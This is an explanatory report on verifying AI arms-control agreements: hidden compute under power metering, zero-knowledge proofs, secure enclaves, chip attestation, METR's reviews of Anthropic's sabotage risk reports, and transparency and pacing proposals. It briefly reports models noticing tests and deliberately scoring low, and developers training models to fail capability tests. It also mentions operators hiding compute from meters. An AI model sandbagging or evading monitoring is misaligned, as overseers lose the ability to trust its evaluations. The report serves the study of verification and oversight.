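Some of this information would help a rival catch up, and some would help it sabotage the project. Sabotage is a serious danger because several strategists already expect states to attack a project that threatens them. Very little of the data would show whether the developer can control the finished model. Declaring runs could therefore make a state less afraid of being overtaken without warning, but would do little to ease its fear of an accident.

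The rival would probably do the inspecting itself. *Who Watches?*, a study from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, found that in arms agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. An international body may not be safer, because Iraq's experience suggests that a rival can infiltrate that too.

The access inspectors would need depends on how well they can detect hidden work from outside. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the least intrusive method, a meter on the power supply. They assumed that the declared work had taken place and asked how much extra work an operator could hide. That amount depends on the energy used per calculation, which the operator can change and the meter cannot measure, so an operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy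 for secret work.

In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real hardware may not reach this worst case, but a schedule designed to cheat hid at least 41 percent. When Kimpson and colleagues let the inspector rerun the declared work under the same conditions and imposed other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent. But to rerun the work, an inspector would presumably need the laboratory's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

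### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse:

1. A state fears that inspectors will spy, so it restricts their access.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that the state is keeping its promise.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

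AI increases the risk that inspections will expose secrets because better analysis extracts more from the same data. An inspector's government could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better tools. The inspected state would have to allow for that when deciding what to share, so a better monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

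History supports the first two steps well. Iraq, interwar Britain and the Soviet Union restricted or refused inspections because they feared what inspections would reveal, and Iraq's restrictions left doubts that contributed to a war. For AI, the power measurements show that limited access leaves a lot of room for cheating.

The third step has happened, but not every time. In the test-ban debate, opponents used real technical doubts to raise the standard. In the current AI debate, Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, already argue that verification based on counting and limiting weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology. But American demands fell during the INF negotiations, and in the 1970s the United States stopped insisting on missile inspections. A September 2026 analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre also found that the intensity of checks rises only partly with the danger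 of the weapon, so governments do not always demand the strictest system they can imagine.

The fourth step can also work in reverse, because a small inspection system can show both sides that inspections do less harm than they feared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments made inspections much stricter, and many states accepted the new rules. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before moving on to the more important long-range ones. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide disorganisation, not secrets that mattered in a war.

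The claim about better analysis is the least certain. Researchers have worked out the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions and from traffic between the chip and its memory, so physical signals can reveal more than an operator intends. But Kimpson and colleagues note that most such work took place in cooperative conditions, where nobody was trying to mislead the observer. Treaty records would also be far less detailed than a direct recording from a chip. There is no public example of a government using AI to extract important secrets from data received under an arms agreement.

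The complete loop is therefore plausible but not an established pattern. Most of its steps have occurred separately in past agreements, and some negotiators stopped the process by accepting a little more doubt. Daley expects that careful design could slow the loop, but says it is still conjecture whether monitoring could keep secrets safe from a determined state.

He proposes joint technical tests before governments commit to positions in treaty talks. Each government could first give its own analysts the records that an agreement would release and ask what they can work out about its laboratories. If the analysts learned little, officials would have a reason to offer more access. If they learned a lot, the government could remove the most revealing data before a rival received it.

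## How to prove a safety claim without showing the evidence

If an inspection leaves out the most revealing records, a rival can still study the rest. Some researchers want to give the rival only a verdict, such as "this model took the agreed test and scored below the agreed limit". The rival would not see the model, its answers or its exact score. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only the verdict.

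A *zero-knowledge proof*, an idea from cryptography, shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what they are.

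### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Nuclear inspectors sometimes need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, for example before its owner dismantles it under a treaty, but they cannot look inside because the design is secret. American inspectors solved an easier version of this problem under the INF Treaty. They used a sensor that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). This kind of measurement still gives inspectors some data about the weapon.

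Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method compares an object with a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The inspector helps choose the template, for example by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. Each detector starts with a count that is the negative of what the template will add. If the agreed total is 10,000 and the template would let 3,000 neutrons through to a detector, the owner sets that detector to 7,000.
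3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object.
4. The two sides send a neutron beam through both, and the inspector reads the detectors.

If the object matches the template, every detector shows about 10,000 and the picture is blank. With these illustrative numbers, random variation would usually be about 100 either way. A fake that let 3,500 neutrons through at the same spot would produce a reading of 10,500, far too high to be chance. The owner builds the same kind of random variation into the starting counts, so the small differences between detectors reveal nothing about the design.

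An owner could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match a fake. The inspector's random choice would expose this half the time, and five repetitions would raise the chance of catching it to 97 percent. Glaser and colleagues preferred detectors that record neutrons as bubbles in a fluid, because electronic ones could hide a way to store or change the counts.

The method has two weak points. If the template is a fake, every matching fake will pass. And if the object does not match the template, the picture is no longer blank, so an honest owner who positions a warhead badly could give away part of its design. Glaser and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations of an unclassified object, and a later experiment used metal cubes instead of real warheads.

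AI has no equivalent of the template, because nobody has a model that both sides accept as safe. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. The AI methods are therefore meant to prove the result of a test, so their verdict can't be more reliable than the test itself.

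### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A developer starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights, which works like the hashes that Anthropic published for unrevealed software flaws. It prevents the developer from swapping in a different model later. A test could then work as follows:

1. The two governments agree on the questions, the scoring program and the limit.
2. The developer runs the test on its own computers and produces a proof that the committed model scored below the limit.
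3. The rival checks the proof, which takes much less computing power than running the test.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a similar system. An auditor learns that the committed weights achieve a stated score on a public test set, but nothing else about the weights or the model's internal calculations. A developer that used other weights or claimed a false score would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. To keep the score secret as well, the developer could prove only that it is below the limit.

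According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can also prove that a committed model gave a particular answer, or that the developer carried out each training step on the data it had committed to. Proving every training step takes a lot of computation, but the computation needed to prove how the finished model performs on an auditor's questions does not depend on how long the training took.

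These proofs still require a lot of computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so a test that normally takes 1,000 hours of chip time would take 70,000 to 95,000. A developer could do this for a short list of questions, but hardly for a hacking test in which many agents work for days.

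Spot checks take less computation than proving every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the model and to a record of its calculations, and the verifier asks to see values at particular positions. The developer can reveal one value and prove that it belongs there without revealing the others. But each value is a real piece of the model or its calculations, so a rival allowed unlimited requests would eventually collect the secret.

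The results of tests that depend on outside systems may be hard to prove, no matter how many resources are available. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on answers from an outside source, even when privacy doesn't matter. A hacking test on a live network could run into these limits, since the network's replies come from outside the model.

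The biggest weakness is the test itself. A developer that has to stay below a danger limit wants its model to score low, and if it knows the questions, it can train the model to fail them. The model may also notice the test and deliberately do badly, as models in the Chinese framework's examples did. Either way, a mathematically correct proof would support a misleading verdict.

### Tests inside secure hardware

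A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that runs approved code on data the computer's owner cannot read. It allows a model to be tested with questions kept secret from its developer, who then cannot easily train the model to fail them. The chip also signs a statement of which code is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed it.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such evaluation of a company's private, advanced model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains the procedure. Two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested the model with unpublished questions from the institute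 and the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Each side submitted its code and data and approved the work before it ran in enclaves on Google's cloud service. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses.

Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and public data. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. According to an article in Lawfare, such software could suit a treaty between the United States and China because a human inspector remembers what he sees, while programmers can write code that stores and sends nothing beyond what the task requires. Both governments can also read that code before it runs.

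The pilot was very different from a test between rivals. It was designed to measure what the model could do, which a developer might want to hide from a foreign government. A treaty version would have to delete the responses and release only the verdict. The enclaves also ran in Google's data centres, so a Chinese official would have to trust an American company and the maker of its chips. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, whose report for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative is the most detailed study of these methods.

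Secret questions also create a risk for the developer, which cannot see what the rival's test does. Some questions might get the model to reveal what it knows about its own training, or the scoring program might hide information in the result. Harack and colleagues want research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner says and nothing else, though they accept that such checks may never be perfect.

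### Chips that attest to how they were used

A developer could pass any of these tests by submitting a weak model and hiding a stronger one. To rule this out, the rival needs evidence about everything the developer's chips have been doing.

Harack and colleagues propose a system with three main parts:

1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces commitments to the data it handles, including code and model weights.
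2. The developer sends the data itself, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, then check it against the agreed rules, including with secret tests. Both sides receive the result, and neither sees the other's data.

The neutral centre could also make power meters more useful by rerunning the declared work, as Kimpson and colleagues' stricter test required, without showing anyone the laboratory's code.

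Security features already in some leading AI chips could make the commitments. This would be the quickest option, but both sides would have to trust the chips. Alternatively, a separate network device could make commitments to all traffic passing through it. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to develop and install, compared with several years for new chip features. Because the devices can use older manufacturing methods, rival countries could make them together. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a similar approach, using equipment that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. Until zero-knowledge proofs become practical, the paper proposes repeating calculations and comparing the results, together with physical monitoring.

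Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect much less progress on AI weapons, because armies move them around and use them for secret work. Their ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could split training among many small sites with little loss.

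A hidden data centre would still defeat the system because it would produce no commitments. Governments would have to find such sites with satellites and spies. Powerful gaming chips are another gap, and regulating them would make an agreement harder to carry out.

### Reviewers who read the hidden parts

Outside review requires no new technology. A developer shows reviewers its full safety report and publishes a version with some passages removed, and the reviewers tell the public whether the missing text matters. They can also judge an argument, which no scoring program can do well. The research group METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports this way several times.

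METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their operators. Anthropic asked METR to assess how much text the company had removed from the report, whether its stated reasons were valid, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

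METR agreed that the risk was low and found the redactions justified. The redactions covered details of training, data filtering, differences between models, and internal research. METR also said which redacted information mattered to its judgement: an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

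METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic without helping the public much, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. METR also dropped an objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models had. METR told readers that the explanation was satisfactory but did not disclose it.

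METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low but criticised the evidence on what the model could do without human help, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR also expected that further training could raise the model's score on a test of covert side tasks above what Anthropic had called an approximate upper limit. A rival would have the same doubt about any verdict of "below the limit", however the developer proved it.

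METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

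A Chinese reader could take some comfort from the low risk, but would also learn that Anthropic has information valuable enough to speed up its competitors, and that METR relied heavily on it in reaching its judgement. An honest account of what is missing can therefore deepen the fear of dominance even when the information itself stays secret.

The terms of a review affect how much a rival should believe it. In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a company with a veto could block an unfavourable review, and outsiders might never know it existed. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and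 whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point.

METR is an American organisation, and Beijing has no way to check its honesty. Anthropic also has to trust it to keep secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A reviewer that held secrets from several countries would attract far more determined spies. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could handle the most sensitive assessments, keeping its methods secret but publishing its conclusions and how uncertain they are. He writes that the panel's findings would reassure nobody if either side doubted its ability to protect information.

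### Checking what the inspectors keep

Daley wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the other side collected, what it kept and what it passed on. He calls this requirement *filterability*. A promise that inspectors will ignore everything else they see is not enough for him. The system should separate the answer about compliance from other information, limit how long anyone stores the data, and give the inspected state records it can audit. The methods differ in how well they could meet this standard:

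| Method | What the inspected state can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof itself, which it produces and sends | What the rival learns by combining the proof with other intelligence |
| Secure enclave | The code, and the size and form of the result | Whether the chip has a hidden flaw |
| Neutral data centre | The building, the equipment and the code | Whether the other side has secretly altered something |
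| Outside reviewers | What they publish, and which files they opened | What they remember and whom they tell |

Daley also wants designers to test how much information leaks when a rival asks repeatedly and combines the answers with other information. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he cautions that this does not establish filterability for a whole agreement that faces a hostile state. He adds that filterability is itself a form of monitoring, so its records would need protection too.

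*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses exchanges in which a system answers questions about its conclusions while trying to keep some information hidden. Even correct answers can together reveal a substantial amount. Shorter exchanges or less precise answers might reveal less but could also make the check less reliable.

### What a bare verdict still reveals

Even if the technology works perfectly and the rival receives only a single message that a certain model passed on a certain day, the rival knows that the model exists, roughly when the developer finished it, and that its score is below the limit.

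Repeated tests reveal more, especially if the rival can choose a new limit each time. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. The rival could ask whether the score is below 50, then below 25 or 75 depending on the answer, halving the possible range with each verdict. Seven verdicts would locate the score to within one point. The agreement would therefore have to fix the limit in advance and restrict how often the rival can ask about the same model.

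Even if the limit stays fixed, a series of verdicts shows how often a developer produces new models. A first failure after several passes shows roughly when its models crossed the limit. An unfinished test also reveals information, because a developer that stops halfway has probably seen something it did not want to report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* recommends counting such interruptions as part of the disclosure.

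A regular schedule would hide some of this. Each developer could submit one verdict every three months, covering all the models it holds, whether or not any are new. The rival would then not learn how many models there are or their exact dates. But a dangerous model could go unreported for up to three months, which may be too long if AI is improving quickly.

Better cryptography cannot help if the verdict itself alarms the rival. A verdict about capability affects a rival very differently from a verdict about control. If the rival learns that every model is below a dangerous level, it might halve s, the chance of a critical capability in the earlier formula. Both fears would then halve, and the total would fall from 28.8 to 14.4.

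Suppose the developer instead proves, without revealing any secrets, that its system can never escape control. The rival learns that the developer can rely on the system, but not how the system works. The chance of escape, p, falls to zero, so the rival's fear of catastrophe disappears, but its fear of dominance rises from 16.8 to 24. If the rival considers dominance worse than an accident and sets D at 120, its total fear rises from 45.6 to 48.

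## Measures that reduce what there is to hide or to fear

A government or company can reduce how much a rival stands to lose by publishing its methods, letting the rival use its models, or slowing down. In the earlier formula, these measures mainly lower D, the harm the rival expects from dominance. Limits on leaks do not change D, so better cryptography cannot make a dependable American system less threatening to Beijing.

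### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, made the most far-reaching proposal of this kind in July 2026. It is part of the group's Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together and slow its development. The group says any transparency system must let each government check the other without trusting it, keep model weights safe from foreign spies, and preserve ordinary customers' access to advanced models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

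The group compares four regimes:

| Regime | What leaves the research site | New models | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers who go home | Allowed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing except finished weights, which go to other secure data centres; researchers and auditors stay on site | Allowed | About 14% |
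| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | Banned | No estimate |

The percentages are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. They suggest that if the official projects made a year's worth of algorithmic progress, a hidden project that collected every leak would get about eight months of it under total transparency, between five and six months under filtered transparency, and less than two under algorithmic security. Some progress would stay secret even under total transparency, because it comes from better training data that the system keeps sealed.

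The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency. Companies would do their research on large campuses that both governments monitor, and would sort their data into three databases:

- The **sealed database** holds the weights, the model's internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody can look inside, including the company's own researchers.
- The **open internal database** holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out. People on the campus can read it directly.
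- The **public database** records everything that enters or leaves the campus. Anyone can ask for material from the open internal database, and the answer then becomes public.

Members of the public could also buy computing time on a campus and run experiments on unfinished models. Separate data centres would run approved models for customers and send out only the models' answers.

To protect the weights, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. Even a thief with the whole connection would need 23 days to send out two terabytes of weights, and would have to hide them in data that everyone can read. The limit would not stop a patient thief by itself, and the plan treats it as one of several layers of defence.

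Total transparency should ease fear of catastrophe because many more people could look for faults. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes how hard it is to look for them today. When METR prepared its risk report on several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

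The plan should also ease fear of dominance, since a rival would learn new methods at the same time as everyone else. Chinese monitors could trace how an American company had trained a model and check it for hidden loyalties. Inspections would become less dangerous too, because inspectors cannot steal research that is already public.

### Why race for a secret nobody can keep?

Companies race to find better algorithms partly to gain an advantage over competitors who lack them. Suppose a research programme costs $300 million and earns $100 million for every month in which competitors lack the result. Six months of secrecy would bring in $600 million, twice what the programme cost. If competitors could copy the result after a week, the company would earn about $25 million and lose most of its investment.

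The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to models that think in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers consider readable reasoning useful for safety because people can monitor it. But each company has a motive to study the alternative in case a competitor develops it first. Under total transparency, a company would immediately see any serious attempt by a competitor, so it would gain little from making its own. Filtered transparency would restore the motive, and might also tempt a company to persuade its auditors that the new design was safer than it looked.

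The argument is stronger for companies than for states. A company that cannot sell an exclusive product may drop the research, but a state may want a better system for its army even if its rival gets the same one.

Covert projects are the plan's greatest weakness. A government with a hidden data centre could obtain about two-thirds of everyone else's progress and ignore the rules that slow them down. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk, partly because it considers algorithms extremely hard to protect from a determined state under any regime. Its main answer is to limit the development of new algorithms so that there is less to leak. It also thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects, and that public evidence would improve regulation. That judgement depends on how large a project a state can hide. If a hidden site could hold enough chips to train a dangerous model,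 publication would give both governments a new reason to fear an accident.

Publishing algorithms would also leave any advantage in computing power in place. If two countries know the same algorithms but one has five times as many chips, it can run five times as many copies of a model and try many more experiments. Chinese officials who had read every American algorithm could therefore still fear American dominance, especially while export controls limited China's supply of chips. Planned Obsolescence notes that computing power makes up a big part of the American lead, though Plan A would restrict competition in computing power too, so the advantage would probably shrink.

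The shrinking lead is also why the United States might refuse. The plan would destroy some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and the AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to dislike it. The Project also worries that companies would avoid research into their models' misbehaviour if they could not hide embarrassing results. The METR author finds total transparency very attractive but expects governments to settle for a more limited form based on outside auditors.

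### Access to models and open weights

A state has less reason to fear a foreign model if it can use the model too. A developer can offer the model as an online service, where it can watch for abuse and refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

The online service is easier to control but less reassuring, because the developer or its government can end it. The American order in June, which led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide, showed how quickly that can happen. A foreign bank that uses the service also has to send its data abroad. Published weights avoid both problems, and because nobody can take them back, they are a more credible promise to share power. But if a developer discovers after publication that its model helps criminals build weapons, it cannot withdraw the model.

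Open weights therefore reverse the problem with evidence of control. They ease fear of dominance and can deepen fear of catastrophe. To show this in the formula, p has to cover misuse by anyone who has a copy as well as an escape. Suppose publishing the weights halves D, from 60 to 30, because the rival now has the same tool:

| Case | s | p | L | D | Catastrophe | Dominance | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
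| Weights private | 0.40 | 0.30 | 100 | 60 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| Weights public, some added misuse | 0.40 | 0.45 | 100 | 30 | 18.0 | 6.6 | 24.6 |
| Weights public, much added misuse | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100 | 30 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 28.8 |

In the last case, the rival is as afraid as before, but 83 percent of its fear now concerns catastrophe, the fear more likely to lead to talks.

Releasing a model reassures a rival only if the model is close to the developer's best. A company that publishes last year's model and keeps a much stronger one has shared little power. Computing power also matters, because a country with few chips can download a large model but cannot run many copies.

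China has made open models part of its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced in July 2025, promotes international open-source communities and presents AI as something all countries should share. Governments that worry about depending on American companies have reason to welcome this. Open models also benefit Chinese companies commercially, because export controls leave those companies short of chips and foreign users can run the models on their own.

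The offer has limited value for officials in Washington. American companies already have stronger models, so a free Chinese one adds little to American power, although it lets American agencies measure Chinese progress. Some officials think China could become dominant another way, if much of the world builds its businesses and public services on Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American open models partly because they could become global standards, so the administration will probably suspect China of the same aim.

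Americans who oppose open weights can also point to military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from military institutions, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Others worry more about criminals and careless users. VandeHei and Allen note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that safety advocates have long warned about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

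The risk of publishing a model's weights rises with its abilities, so a developer may stop publishing them when doing so would reassure a rival most. DeepSeek's December policy, which sets the strictest conditions for its strongest models, allows for this.

A developer could reduce the conflict by delaying publication of a model's weights. It could give defenders in both countries early access to find and fix flaws, then publish the weights once the model's attacks no longer work against updated software. This suits hacking better than biology, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Early access for Chinese defenders would also have to include organisations that the US government does not trust.

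### Observation from outside

A government can learn some things about a rival's AI project without the rival disclosing anything. Satellite images show where a data centre is, how fast it is growing and how much cooling equipment it has. Analysts can estimate its power supply from that equipment and from its substations and generators. Records from chipmakers, customs offices and large buyers suggest how many advanced chips a country has, though they may omit smuggled chips.

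A site's power supply can be used to estimate roughly how much computing it could do. Nvidia's H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. At 40 percent of their top speed, these chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days. That is about 100 times the usual outside estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

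This gives an upper limit on how much computation one training run could use with that type of chip, but newer chips can do several times as much with the same power. The operator may also be using most of the chips to answer customers' questions, which looks much the same as training from a satellite.

Better algorithms are also invisible from outside. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory could get nearly three times as much from the same data centre after a year. That gain could matter more than a new building, and satellites could not detect it.

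In the formula, outside observation mostly helps a rival estimate s, the chance of a critical capability. It can alarm a government that has underestimated its rival or calm one that has overestimated it, as it did in 1961 when the United States learned how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The evidence is harder to dismiss as propaganda because the observed state did not choose what to show.

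Satellite imagery reveals almost nothing about p. A building does not show whether its operators test for deception, read their monitoring alerts or know how to shut a system down. A careful laboratory and a reckless one could have the same kind of building, the same chips and the same electricity use. At most, satellites could show a broad physical change, such as a halt to construction, which might happen because the company had run out of money.

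Washington may also remain more uncertain about Chinese computing power than Beijing is about American computing power, even if both have equally good satellites. American companies tell shareholders how much they spend on data centres, and many need public permits to build them. American analysts find fewer comparable documents about Chinese sites, so they have to rely more on satellites and spies.

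### Amodei's plan for a slower frontier

Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that Beijing criticised. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do if it were more capable. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment research.

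On 30 November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible American law. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
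3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an expert agency extend the period.
5. The government could stop the training or use of models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

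The waiting period addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let this happen without human intervention or understanding. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps without a law requiring them. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and calls this an experiment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. The company said no particular incident caused the training delay.

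Critics disagree about whether these delays are long enough to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström calculates that if loss of control is six model generations away, a 14-day delay for each would add only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

Even 84 days may be generous, because Häggström assumes that nobody makes any progress during a wait. A company could in fact continue its research with older models. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). His middle estimates are:

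| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. All the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period matters more than the training delay, which got most of the headlines.

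### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. In September, he had said that AI developers should face product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

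Fixed costs favour large companies, but Amodei's proposals target frontier developers, so most small custom models should fall outside them. He told Fortune (2026) in August that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. A threshold could still cover a small company that customised a very capable open-weight model. Liability is a poor substitute for advance checks when the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay. Amodei wants both liability and advance checks, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

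Sacks's objection matters to Beijing mainly because it suggests the plan may never become law. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing to slow AI development, though the leading laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Chinese officials can see that several American companies say they want to slow down, but no American rule yet requires those companies to do so.

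### When a delay reassures a rival

A rival may care as much about what a company delays as about how long the delay lasts:

| Delay | What a foreign government can see | Likely effect on its fear of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in general releases | No new public model | Rises if the company keeps using a stronger model that the rival cannot buy |
| A pause in initial training | Almost nothing, since the chips can do other work | Falls slightly if the rival catches up |
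| A wait before a model improves its successors | Nothing without inside access | Falls only if the lead shrinks, because the company can still use the model for other purposes, including finding software flaws |

All three could ease fear of catastrophe if the rival believed that developers were using the time well. A Chinese official cannot check that from Beijing. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators partly to make such promises verifiable. They could publish the dates on which a company finished a model and first used it for AI research. But the evaluators would probably be American, and Beijing would have to trust them. Chinese monitors or the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would offer better evidence but would require much more intrusive access.

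Anthropic's announcement that it would delay training is weak evidence of sacrifice. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but a sceptic in Beijing could say that the company lost nothing by appearing careful.

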